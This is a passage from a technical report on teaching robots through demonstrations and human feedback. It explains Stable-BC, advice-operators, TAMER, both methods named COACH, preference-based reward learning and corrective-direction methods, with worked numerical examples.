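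Noise also raised the success rate on the tool-hanging task, where chunking had helped. But noise can hurt when the chunks are long, because the teacher's later actions in a chunk respond to unpredictable disturbances that happened after the policy's last observation. Long chunks also leave the robot moving without sensor feedback. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 actions lasts about a second and a half.

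### Stable-BC: training a policy to return

In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) change the training objective and leave the demonstrations as they are. If a robot at position x moves with velocity π(x), a small deviation e from a demonstrated position changes at the rate π′(x)·e, where π′ is the slope of the policy π. The deviation grows if the slope is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Ordinary cloning fits the policy's value at each recorded state, but if the teacher never left the path, the recordings don't determine the slope in directions away from the path.

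Stable-BC adds a penalty for slopes that make deviations grow. With several state variables, a matrix A replaces the slope, and the real parts of its eigenvalues σ_i are the rates at which deviations grow or shrink. In the notation used earlier for cloning, training minimises

Σ_j [ ‖a_j − μ(s_j, θ)‖² + λ Σ_i max(0, Re σ_i) ],

where A is calculated separately at each recorded state and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

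Calculating A requires a model of how the robot moves. The exponential lower bound for stable robots assumes that the learner doesn't have one. Stable-BC uses the model to add a training penalty that favors safe reactions, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will be stable.

The method is harder to apply when the robot interacts with something it can't model, such as another car. Mehta and colleagues then penalise instability only in the robot's own motion, and add a second penalty on how strongly the robot reacts to its surroundings. If the second penalty is too heavy, the robot becomes very stable but ignores the other car, so the developer has to weight the penalties to avoid this.

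Mehta and colleagues compared Stable-BC with DART and ordinary behavior cloning on a simulated drone that had to fly past seven obstacles while noise disturbed its actions. They trained each method 10 times and flew each policy 100 times. Stable-BC reached its best success rate with fewer demonstrations than DART or ordinary cloning. But it used the equations of the drone's motion, which the other two methods didn't, so the comparison doesn't show that Stable-BC's penalty is better than DART's added noise when both methods have the same information.

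At a simulated road junction, Stable-BC also did better than ordinary cloning and CCIL, a method that learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and uses it to generate extra examples. This held when the other driver no longer made way for the robot car and when that car started from new positions. Adding CCIL's examples to Stable-BC made almost no difference.

In another test, ten people each controlled a robot arm for about two and a half minutes as it hit an air hockey puck against the far side of the table. Mehta and colleagues trained policies on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data and counted consecutive successful hits, up to 25. With each amount of data, Stable-BC made significantly more hits than cloning.

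When trained on 1,200 seconds of data pooled from all ten people, cloning and Stable-BC made about the same number of hits. So twenty minutes of ordinary demonstrations was enough for cloning to catch up without disturbances, a stability penalty or feedback. The pooled data was probably also more varied, because ten people don't play in exactly the same way, and the trial can't separate the effects of variety and quantity. Stable-BC still moved more smoothly, with fewer changes of direction per hit.

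Zhang and colleagues assume in their chunking proof that the policy plans each chunk as if it were steering a stable system. They mention that penalties of this kind might meet that assumption, but they didn't test chunking with such penalties.

### The cost of planning for mistakes

All these methods replace some of the teacher's feedback with knowledge that somebody needs in advance.

| Method | What the developer must know | Extra work for the teacher | What it may leave uncovered |
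|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera views | The camera's geometry and a formula for recovery | None | Any change other than the chosen shifts |
| DART | Roughly how large the finished policy's errors will be | Recovering from disturbances, over two or more rounds | States that random command errors rarely produce |
| Noise of a fixed size | How much noise the robot can tolerate | Recovering from disturbances, in one round | States that random command errors rarely produce |
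| Action chunking | That the robot is stable by itself | None | Events during a chunk |
| Stable-BC | How the robot moves | None | States far from the recordings |

Deliberate disturbances can be dangerous. Adding noise to a van's steering on a real road could cause an accident, a risk Pomerleau's software avoided by shifting the image instead of the van. Even in simulation, Zhang and colleagues had to limit the noise on Humanoid because it made the figure fall and cut the recordings short. They also warn that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots. Running a partly trained policy to collect expert labels may be even more dangerous, judging by DAgger's low rewards on Humanoid.

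Adding noise also requires software that can alter the teacher's commands before they reach the motors. This is easy with a joystick, but a teacher who moves the arm by hand sends no commands to alter.

Some mistakes are hard to produce with any reasonable amount of noise. A robot that mistakes a sauce bottle for the mustard may reach for it smoothly and accurately, with every action wrong for the same reason. Independent random pushes would almost never produce this movement, and a competent teacher would correct the first few pushes anyway. A developer who sees the robot reach for the wrong bottle can record a recovery from that point, but the developer had to run the learned policy to discover that this recovery was missing.

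## Experiments in which a teacher critiques or corrects recorded executions

After a robot reaches for the wrong bottle, its developer has a log of every state it passed through and every action it chose. Brenna Argall, Brett Browning and Manuela Veloso developed several ways for a teacher to give feedback on such a log after the run. The teacher either marks part of the run as bad or changes the actions in it, and the program then updates the policy. They also compared corrections with further demonstrations, which bears directly on how a teacher's time is better spent.

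### Binary critiquing

Argall, Browning and Veloso began by introducing *binary critiquing* in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (2007). The teacher flags the parts of an execution that went badly but does not correct them.

The policy in this work is a nearest-neighbour rule. The program stores every state-action pair from the demonstrations. In a new state, it finds the closest stored state and copies the action recorded there. The program can therefore trace each action in an execution to the stored pair that produced it.

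When the teacher flags a stretch, the program makes the responsible points count as further away. Each stored point has a scaling factor m, which starts at 1, and the policy picks the point with the smallest m·d, where d is the distance to the current state. If the teacher flags a step at which the chosen point was at distance d, the program increases that point's m by

min(1, κ/d), with κ = 0.1.

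A point at distance 0.2 therefore gains 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A point at distance 0.05 gains 1, the limit, because its ratio is 2. Close points get the larger penalty, which makes sense because a close match that leads to a bad action is probably a bad example. A distant point may be a good example that the policy used in the wrong place because it had nothing nearer.

Suppose the policy copied point A, at distance 0.2, and the next-closest point, B, is at distance 0.25. If the teacher flags the mistake once, A's scaled distance becomes 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the robot will copy B the next time it is in this state. If B were at 0.35, the policy would still choose A, and the teacher would have to flag the same mistake again.

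Under this rule, the first flag adds 0.1 to A's scaled distance from the flagged state, or doubles that distance if it was less than 0.1. But the factor belongs to the stored point, so it also applies in every other state where A might be the best match. For example, a point flagged at a distance of 0.05 gets a factor of 2, which adds 0.05 to its distance in the flagged state but adds 0.3 in a state 0.3 away, where the policy will treat the distance as 0.6.

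### Intercepting a ball

Argall, Browning and Veloso tested binary critiquing on a simulated robot that had to intercept a moving ball. A hand-written controller provided the demonstrations, and a human teacher watched the learner practise and flagged the parts that went badly.

Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) reported in *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* that the critiques improved the policy and that the learner surpassed its demonstrator in both success and efficiency. This was possible because the demonstrations came from a controller and the critiques from a person, who can see that a robot is about to miss the ball without being able to write a controller that catches it. More demonstrations from the same controller might have brought the learner closer to the controller's level, but there was no reason to expect them to take it much further.

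Some corrections were lost during practice, and the scaling factors can easily cause this. Suppose the robot does well in one state by copying point A, which is 0.1 away, while the next-nearest point, C, is 0.15 away. A teacher then flags A for a mistake in a different state, where A was only 0.05 away, and A's factor rises to 2. In the first state, A's scaled distance is now 0.2, so the robot copies C instead. If C's action is wrong there, the robot now fails in a state it used to handle correctly, even though the teacher was right to flag A.

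A more basic limit is that a nearest-neighbour policy can only output actions that are in its data. Suppose the wheeled robot has drifted left and needs to turn right at 0.3 radians per second, but the teacher always drove nearly straight in that part of the room, and no turn rate recorded there exceeds 0.05. Each time the teacher flags a stored point, the robot tries the next nearest one, so it moves on to points from less and less similar situations and may never find a suitable turn. Argall, Browning and Veloso acknowledged that critique can't repair errors caused by inadequate training data.

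The improvement in the ball test shows that a person's marks can help a policy use its recordings better, by avoiding bad examples and bad matches. It doesn't show that marks can supply an action missing from the recordings.

### Advice-operators

To supply missing actions, the teacher has to say something about what the robot should have done. In principle the teacher could give the right turn rate and speed for every step, as with expert labels, but few people can express a driving correction in radians per second. Argall, Browning and Veloso's solution was the *advice-operator*, a named correction, such as "increase speed", that the computer turns into numbers.

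Formally, an advice-operator is a function that takes a recorded state-action pair and returns a pair with the same state and a changed action. The algorithm that uses these operators is called Advice-Operator Policy Improvement, or A-OPI:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the program derives a policy.
2. The robot runs the policy while software records the states and actions.
3. The teacher selects a stretch of the run and an operator.
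4. The program applies the operator to every step in the stretch and adds the resulting pairs to the training data.
5. The program derives a new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Here is an invented example. The wheeled robot approaches its marked spot too slowly, and the software records its state and action 10 times a second. The teacher selects two seconds of the run and chooses "increase speed", which the developer has defined as a 25% increase. These are four of the 20 new pairs:

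| Time | Distance to the spot | Speed the policy chose | Speed in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 3.00 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 2.80 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 2.60 m | 0.44 m/s | 0.55 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 2.38 m | 0.48 m/s | 0.60 m/s |

One piece of advice has produced 20 labels with exact numbers, in states that the learner itself reached, without anyone having to put the robot back in those states. Unlike binary critiquing, this method can also introduce actions that don't occur anywhere in the demonstrations.

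But the new pairs still contain states from the slow run. The state in this example includes the robot's speed, and the table has a pair for a robot 2.60 m from the spot and moving at about 0.4 m/s. After the update, the robot will pass the same point at about 0.5 m/s, which is a different state and may again have no data near it. A-OPI therefore runs the new policy and collects more advice, just as DAgger collects new labels after every round of training.

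### How the policy absorbs a correction

The tests in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (2012) used a policy that was a form of locally weighted averaging. The robot's action was an average of the recorded actions, with more weight on those from states similar to its current one. The program recalculated this average at every step, so updating the policy only required adding the new state-action pairs to the data.

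The old pairs stay in the average and dilute the correction. Suppose the demonstrations near some state average 0.40 m/s, and a single corrected pair of 0.50 m/s has as much weight as all of them combined. The robot will then drive at 0.45 m/s. If the teacher asks for more speed again, the program adds a pair of 0.45 × 1.25 ≈ 0.56 m/s, and the average rises to about 0.49 m/s. The teacher may have to repeat the same advice over several runs before the robot fully follows it. In practice, correcting a long stretch of a run adds many similar pairs, so the first correction may have a larger effect.

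In the same framework, the teacher can also mark a stretch as good, and the program then adds its pairs to the data unchanged. Approval is an advice-operator that leaves the action as it is, and it makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did. In binary critiquing, by contrast, the teacher's marks only increased the distance to stored points.

### Who builds the operators

Somebody has to define the operators before the teacher can use them. Argall and colleagues used nine in one set of tests in the 2012 article. Six were basic, and they built the other three by combining simpler operators, a method they call *operator-scaffolding*. For example, a developer might combine "slow down" and "turn faster" into "tighten the turn". The order of the operators can change the result. Adding 0.1 m/s to a speed of 0.4 m/s and then increasing the result by half gives 0.75 m/s, but increasing the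 speed by half first and then adding 0.1 m/s gives 0.7 m/s.

The developer also has to choose sensible sizes for the corrections. Argall and colleagues suggest that if the robot has no fixed rate of change for some part of its action, the developer can use the average rate from the demonstrations. The robot's physical limits, or those set in its controller, determine the maximum.

Fixed step sizes make the corrections coarse. Suppose the right turn rate is 0.33 radians per second, the policy outputs 0.20, and each use of "turn more" adds 25%. If the policy fully adopted each correction, it would move to 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.39. The closest value, 0.31, is about 5% off, and for other targets the closest value can be about 11% off. Smaller steps would allow more precision but require more rounds of advice.

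An operator relies on the developer's knowledge of the robot, much as Pomerleau's software used a formula for steering the van back to the road. The operator is more flexible because the teacher decides where to apply it after seeing the mistake, but the developer still has to foresee what kinds of correction people will need. "Increase speed" is easy to define for a wheeled robot, but it is much harder to tell which short list of operators would let a person correct a hand that grasps a bottle at a bad angle. Later researchers tried to make correction easier by letting teachers speak their corrections or give only a direction.

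### Connecting the teacher's remark to the right steps

A mobile robot's controller may make dozens of decisions a second, too many for a person to comment on each one. If the teacher instead gives one score for a whole run, the score doesn't show which decisions raised or lowered it. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, when a reward arrives long after the action that caused it.

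To deal with this, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2010), in *Mobile robot motion control from demonstration and corrective feedback*, paired the advice-operators with a framework named Focused Feedback for Mobile Robot Policies (F3MRP). For each run, the software keeps one record of the robot's position and heading on the floor and a synchronised record of the observations and actions that the learning program uses. The teacher selects part of the path on the floor, and the software finds the matching observations and actions.

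The two records can look very different. The policy for the wheeled robot might receive only the distance and angle to the marked spot, and a column of such numbers would mean little to most teachers. A teacher who sees the path can pick out the bend where the robot swung too wide. The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the teacher marks the start and end of the selection. If the selection in the earlier example began half a second too early, the program would also increase the robot's speed at five steps where it was already fine.

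F3MRP can also display how well the existing data support each part of the path. To estimate this, Argall and colleagues fitted a Poisson distribution to the distances between states and the recorded data, because distances are never negative and often cluster near zero. A teacher who sees that a bad stretch lies far from any recorded data has reason to suspect that a lack of data is the cause. At least some of their tests used an earlier version of the framework without this display, so those results don't depend on it.

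### Corrections against more demonstrations

Argall and colleagues first tested A-OPI in 2008 on a Segway RMP, a two-wheeled research robot, which had to drive to a target position. The teacher's advice made the policy succeed more often and reach the target more accurately. The researchers also tried the usual remedy of giving more demonstrations, and found that the corrected policy's performance was "similar or superior" to that of the policy trained on them.

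The 2009 paper that introduced the comparison with binary critiquing and the 2010 chapter reach nearly the same conclusion, using the same algorithm and the same type of robot, so it is safer to treat these three publications as one line of evidence than as three independent confirmations. Their shared conclusion is fairly modest, since "similar or superior" includes a tie. But even a tie means that a teacher could improve a physical robot about as much by editing its runs as by driving it again, which would be useful wherever driving is difficult or dangerous.

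Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012) make the stronger claim in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*. They again improved a policy with feedback and, separately, with further demonstrations. Feedback improved performance more and produced a smaller dataset. The two sets of new data also fell in different areas of the state and action spaces.

It is unclear whether the article reports another trial on the Segway, because it cites a simulation study by Argall and colleagues for the full details of one of its test domains.

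Correction produces a smaller dataset partly because it adds only the steps the teacher selected, while a demonstration adds every step of the drive, including long stretches the robot already handled well. At 10 records a second, a new 10-second demonstration adds 100 pairs, whereas correcting two seconds of a run adds 20. The advantage disappears if the teacher corrects the entire run or demonstrates only the beginning of it.

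A smaller dataset doesn't necessarily mean less work for the teacher. To correct those two seconds, the teacher has to watch the whole run, find the stretch that went wrong and choose an operator. A practised driver might record another 10-second demonstration in less time. Having fewer pairs does help the policy used in these tests, because the program searches the data at every step while the robot is moving.

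The coverage argument predicts the difference in where the data fell, but the actions also differed. An operator can produce a speed or turn rate that the teacher never used with the joystick, so corrections may have helped by adding data in new states, by adding better actions, or both. A researcher could separate these effects by having the teacher name joystick commands for the same recorded states and comparing those commands with the operators' output.

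One of the authors gave both the demonstrations and the feedback in the 2012 comparison, so a difference in skill between two teachers can't explain the result. But an author knows which method the article is proposing, how each operator changes the data and what kind of data the algorithm needs. Someone who had never seen the operators might choose the wrong one or apply it to the wrong part of the execution. The comparison therefore shows what an expert user can achieve with this kind of feedback, but gives little indication of how a newcomer would do.

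The operators also gave the feedback method information that the demonstrations lacked, because a developer had already worked out how to turn "increase speed" into suitable numbers for this robot. It would be fairer to say the experiment compared demonstrations with feedback that used operators built for the robot. The size of the dataset doesn't reflect the time needed to build them.

The Segway tests compared feedback with the usual practice of adding demonstrations, so a better result for feedback there doesn't mean that it would beat demonstrations designed to include recoveries. Ordinary drives to the target tend to repeat what the policy has already learned, and in the cupboard trial with DART, the robot learned far more from disturbed demonstrations. The Segway tests also covered only one type of robot and few tasks, so it is hard to say how far the result extends beyond wheeled robots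 whose actions are a speed and a turn rate.

### Joining simple skills into a new task

Feedback can also help a robot perform a task that nobody has demonstrated as a whole. *Teacher feedback to scaffold and refine demonstrated motion primitives* (Argall, Veloso and Browning, 2011) presents a method for this called Feedback for Policy Scaffolding. The teacher first demonstrates simple skills, or *motion primitives*. The robot runs each one on its own, and the teacher corrects the execution. The robot then attempts a longer task that combines the skills, and the teacher corrects that too.

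The second round of correction matters because skills that work separately may fail when joined. Suppose the wheeled robot has learned to drive straight at 0.6 m/s and to turn at 0.2 m/s. In the turning demonstrations, it moved slowly from the start, and a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second gave a curve with a radius of 0.4 m. If it enters the turn at 0.6 m/s, the same turn rate gives a radius of 1.2 m until it slows down, and in a narrow corridor it would hit the wall. The demonstrations cover each skill well, but neither set shows the robot starting a turn at 0.6 m/s.

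A teacher could fix this by selecting the last second before the turn and choosing "reduce speed". An extra demonstration of either skill alone would probably miss the problem again. A demonstration of the whole route would include the transition, but Argall and colleagues were interested in tasks that are difficult to demonstrate in full. They also note that developers can reuse the same primitives in several larger tasks.

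In simulation, the method produced a working policy for the new task, and feedback improved its success, speed and efficiency. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009), in *Learning mobile robot motion control from demonstrated primitives and human feedback*, had reported a similar result for an earlier version, also in simulation. In both cases they concluded that feedback made it possible to build the policy, as well as improving it. Feedback had a smaller role in the Segway trials, where the teacher had already demonstrated the whole task. However, the developer had to choose the primitives for the new task, and a poor choice could leave the teacher with a lot to correct.

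Argall later applied the idea to a physical humanoid robot, the iCub. *Tactile Guidance for Policy Refinement and Reuse*, by Argall, Sauser and Billard, introduced the touch-pad corrections described near the start of the report. A teacher used them to improve a demonstrated grasp and to build policies for tasks that had no demonstrations of their own. The demonstrations showed the robot how to grasp a ball in one place, and the teacher adapted this to a ball in a different place and to a bottle by nudging the arm as it moved.

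This algorithm also counters the dilution that slowed corrections in the averaging example, by weighting the data points. Argall and colleagues give each old point a weight of (1 − w)·N_c/(N + N_c) and each corrected point a weight of w·N/(N + N_c), where N is the number of old points, N_c is the number of corrected ones, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of the corrections.

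For a fixed w, the corrected points together carry a share w of the total weight, however few of them there are. With 900 old points, 100 corrected points and w = 0.7, each old point has a weight of 0.03 and each corrected point 0.63. The old points' weights add up to 27 and the corrected points' to 63, so the corrections carry 70% of the total weight although they make up 10% of the data. In the actual algorithm, w varies during the movement.

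This weighting depends on good corrections, because the algorithm favours newer data regardless of its quality, who provided it, or by what method. On the iCub, a second person gave the corrections. If that person had been less skilled, a few poor corrections could have overridden many good demonstrations.

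## Experiments with ratings, comparisons and short corrections

A developer had to define each of Argall's advice-operators before a teacher could use it. Other methods need less preparation. A person watches the learner, often a neural network, and presses a key, picks the better of two clips or says a few words, without having to perform the task.

These signals differ in how much information they give the learner. Suppose the wheeled robot needs a particular turn rate, and we divide the possible rates into 20 equal bins. An expert label gives the right bin immediately. If the teacher can say only "more" or "less", the robot can keep trying the middle of the remaining range and will find the right bin within five tries. If the teacher can say only "good" or "bad", the robot has to try the bins one at a time, which takes 10.5 tries on average. For an arm with six joints there are 64 million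 combinations of bins, but a teacher who gives a direction for every joint still needs only five rounds.

Real teachers make mistakes, so five rounds is an optimistic estimate. But ratings can also do better than this, because a rating measures how bad an action was and a network can generalise from one turn rate to similar ones.

### TAMER: predicting the teacher's rating

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method in which a person watches the learner and rates its actions by button or by voice. The program learns to predict the rating each action would get, then always takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

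Let φ(s, a) be a list of numbers that describes state s and action a, and let the predicted rating be Ĥ(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where w is a list of adjustable weights. When the person gives a rating h, the program updates the weights by

w ← w + η·(h − Ĥ(s, a))·φ(s, a),

where η is a small step size. If the person gives no rating, nothing changes, because they may have looked away or may be satisfied.

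Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, since an action may lead to reward only much later. TAMER uses only the next rating. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it. Using only the next rating turns the problem into supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning, except that the data come from states the learner reached.

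In many tasks, the learner also doesn't need to experiment deliberately. If the trainer keeps rating an action badly, its predicted rating drops below another action's, and the learner tries the other action instead. This works when the trainer knows how good the alternatives are, but the learner may never try a good action that the trainer hasn't thought of.

An earlier paper, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), tested the method on Tetris. By its third game, the learner cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that learned without a person. Those programs are a weak comparison for our purposes because they had no human help. Knox and Stone didn't compare ratings with demonstrations, but they do give a reason to prefer ratings in some tasks. Piloting a simulated helicopter takes an expert, while many more people can see whether it is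 flying well.

### COACH: rating an action against current behaviour

TAMER treats a rating as a fixed property of the action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people don't rate this way. In its experiment, online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a slider from a mild electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (50).

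The dog's behaviour was scripted to be bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route) in the first two episodes. In the last episode, every dog took the detour. The workers therefore all rated the same first step from the same square, but their average ratings were 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. On average, they rated the step positively only when the detour was an improvement on the dog's earlier behaviour.

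MacGlashan and colleagues model trainers' feedback with the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions the policy would take in that state. Suppose turning in place is worth 0 to the wheeled robot, a gentle turn is worth 5 and the ideal turn is worth 8. While the robot nearly always turns in place, the gentle turn has an advantage of about 5. Once the robot has learned the ideal turn, the gentle turn has an advantage of about −3. The ideal turn's advantage shrinks to zero as it becomes routine, much as trainers stop praising what they have come to expect.

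Their method, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the rating f directly to change the policy's weights θ:

Δθ = α·f·∇π(a|s) / π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action the learner took, ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and α is a step size. Praise raises the action's probability and punishment lowers it. For example, if a single weight sets the log-odds of turning right, the current probability is 20%, and α is 0.5, then a rating of 1 for a right turn raises the weight by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability becomes about 27%.

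Fading praise does little harm under this rule, but it can make TAMER unlearn a good action. Suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 1 for the ideal turn and 0.5 for the gentle one. The trainer, now used to the ideal turn, rates it only 0.2. If each update moves the prediction halfway to the new rating, it falls to 0.6 and then to 0.4. That is below the 0.5 predicted for the gentle turn, so the robot goes back to the gentle turn.

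COACH has to try actions at random, because it can make an action more likely only after taking it. This is manageable when there are only a few actions. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera data.

If the ratings equal the advantage, the basic rule converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues showed that COACH can perform poorly under three plausible rating schemes, including one based on the advantage. They proposed a variant that updates by episode and proved that it converges under all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn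 from raw images in Minecraft.

### Marking deliberate mistakes

A rating can also make a bad demonstration useful. Beck, Papakipos and Littman (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, had a person drive a simulated car well for 20 minutes, swerve from side to side for 20 minutes, and spend another 20 minutes drifting to the edge of the road, staying there a while and coming back.

A critic then showed which way the steering was wrong by turning a steering wheel, and software converted this into a score f between −1 and 1. Training minimises

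f·(θ − θ̂)²,

where θ is the driver's steering angle and θ̂ is the network's. With f = 1 this is ordinary cloning. With a negative f, the network moves away from what the driver did.

Pushing a network away from a mistake doesn't always move it towards the right action. Suppose the driver steered at −1, the critic gave this a score of −1, and the right angle was 1. If the network currently predicts −2, training pushes it towards −3. In COACH, a learner that stops taking a bad action also stops getting feedback on it, but training on a fixed recording repeats the same push on every pass through the data.

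Even so, the network stayed on the road more than 1.5 times as long, averaged over three training runs, as one cloned only from the positively scored actions. Both networks could learn from the recoveries, so the gain probably came from the negative scores and the finer gradations in the positive ones. Because a human did all the driving, the experiment supports demonstrating planned mistakes, as in the previous sections, but is not evidence for feedback on the learner's own executions.

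### Fitting a reward to choices between clips

People may find it easier to say which of two runs was better than to give each a score. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two short clips of the learner and chooses the better one. The program fits a reward function to these choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize that reward.

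A neural network gives a reward to each observation and action. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these rewards over the two clips. The model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training raises the predicted rewards for what happened in it and lowers those for what happened in the first.

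The clips generally start from different states, because the method doesn't assume that anyone can return the robot to an earlier state. To avoid wasting the person's time, the program trains several reward models and shows the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most.

With about 700 comparisons, the learner nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were mixed, with about 5,500 comparisons from people. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Few people could have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot's joints.

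*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, notes that the feedback in this work could cover as little as 1% of the learner's actions. The learner practised on its own the rest of the time. Comparisons can therefore save the teacher's time while using many executions, which are easy to run in a simulator but wear out a physical robot. The survey also describes later work by Ibarz and colleagues, who first trained the learner on demonstrations and then treated each demonstration as better than any of the learner's own runs.

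A newer approach leaves out the reward model. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the probability of preferring the first clip depends on how likely the policy would be to produce each one. If π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in clip τ, the formula is

π(τ₁)^α / (π(τ₁)^α + π(τ₂)^α),

where α > 0 sets how strongly a difference counts. If the policy would produce the first clip's actions with a probability of 2% and the second's with 1%, the formula gives 67% for α = 1 and 80% for α = 2. Training then changes the policy itself to fit the person's choices. The same method accepts comparisons between single actions, which say more about what to do in a given state than a choice between whole clips.

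A comparison only ranks what the learner did, however the program uses it. If the robot turns much too late in both clips, choosing the better clip doesn't show the robot when to turn.

### Another COACH: "more" and "less"

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar also named their method COACH, but their acronym stands for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, and the update rule is different. In *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback* (2019), the teacher presses a key to say that an action should have been larger or smaller, instead of rating it.

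*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains how the program decides on the size of the change. It fits two functions of the state. One is the policy, and the other, H(s), predicts the teacher's next signal from past signals in similar states. For a signal h of 1 ("more") or −1 ("less"), the program changes the policy's weights by

Δθ = (|H(s)| + c)·h·e·f(s),

where f(s) describes the state, e is a fixed error size and c is a small constant that keeps the step above zero.

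Suppose e = 0.1 radians per second, c = 0.1 and the state description is just the number 1. If the teacher has said "more" several times in a row, H might be 0.9, and the next "more" raises the turn rate by 0.1. If the teacher has been alternating between "more" and "less", H is close to zero and the turn rate changes by only about 0.01. The steps therefore get smaller near the right value, whereas fixed advice-operators can't adjust their step size.

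Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the method to neural networks and called it D-COACH. The network trains on the executed action plus h·e as if it were an expert label. Each signal moves the learner in the right direction, so it doesn't have to find the right action by chance. D-COACH learned working policies for two simulated problems and one on a real robot, without a reward function.

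### Correcting where the robot should be

A teacher may know that a robot's hand should be higher without knowing which joints to move. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020) let people correct the state instead of the action. The program computes the desired next state as s + h·e, where s is the current state, h is the teacher's signal and e sets the size of the correction. It then samples many possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and executes the one that comes closest to the desired state. For example, if the hand is at a height of 40 cm and the teacher presses "up", the program might aim for 45 cm and choose among 1,000 joint commands.

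To make these predictions, the program first needs a model of how the robot moves. It learned this model from 500 random actions in the pole-balancing task, 10,000 with a simulated arm and 20,000 with a lunar lander. These actions take no effort from the teacher, but they are a form of exploration and could be dangerous on a robot that can fall or hit something.

Eight people taught the pole task, eight the arm and six the lander. Each person also controlled the system directly by keyboard, and the researchers cloned policies from that person's more successful runs. On average, the policies trained with state corrections scored higher than both the cloned policies and the people themselves. One would expect this when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. The pole and the lander are unstable, so controlling them by keyboard required quick reactions.

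State corrections had a less clear advantage over D-COACH's action corrections. People found state corrections less mentally demanding on the pole task (0.29 against 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1) and on the arm (0.53 against 0.63), but equally demanding on the lander. The lander crashed less often with state corrections, but people struggled to teach it to land, and it tended to fly out of the frame.

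Jauhri and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to lower a ball swinging on a thread into a cup. The arm succeeded reliably after 60 episodes of 30 seconds, or half an hour of execution. They didn't test any other method on that task.

### Directions combined with reinforcement learning

With D-COACH and the methods before it, improvement depends on a person who keeps watching. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a network to stand in for the teacher. The teacher labels a few hundred actions as right, too far clockwise or too far anticlockwise. The network learns to predict the correction ϕ(s, a) for any state and action, and the program applies it repeatedly:

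a_{k+1} = a_k + ϕ(s, a_k).

If each correction is 20 degrees, an action that is 60 degrees off takes three corrections to fix. But each one takes the action further from those the teacher labelled, so errors can compound from one correction to the next, before the robot moves. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect new labels on the corrected actions, as DAgger does, and sometimes limit how far the corrections may move the action.

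They used the corrections to guide a reinforcement learner in every second practice episode. One task was a simulated game of billiards, and the other was steering a four-legged robot to a goal with laser range measurements. A program played the teacher, so they could compare different kinds of label under the same conditions. The table shows roughly how many labels gave a similar benefit:

| Kind of label | Billiards | Navigation |
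|---|---|---|
| Direction | 500 to 1,000 | 350 to 500 |
| Good or bad | About five times as many | Nearly ten times as many |
| Demonstrated action | 500 to 1,000 | 50 to 100 |

Much of the difference between directions and ratings follows from the set-up. The learner's labelled actions pointed in random directions, and in the navigation task an action was "good" only if it was within 20 degrees of the correct direction. About eight ratings in nine would therefore be "bad", and each would rule out only a ninth of the circle, while a direction such as "clockwise" rules out about half.

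Demonstrations did well in navigation because heading for the goal works most of the time, and a network can learn that from very few examples. In billiards, where the right shot depends on the positions of all the balls, directions did as well as or slightly better than demonstrated shots.

The researchers also gave 500 labels themselves in less than 40 minutes. A policy trained in simulation with these labels steered a real ANYmal robot through obstacle courses with few collisions, though the researchers report no success rate for these runs.

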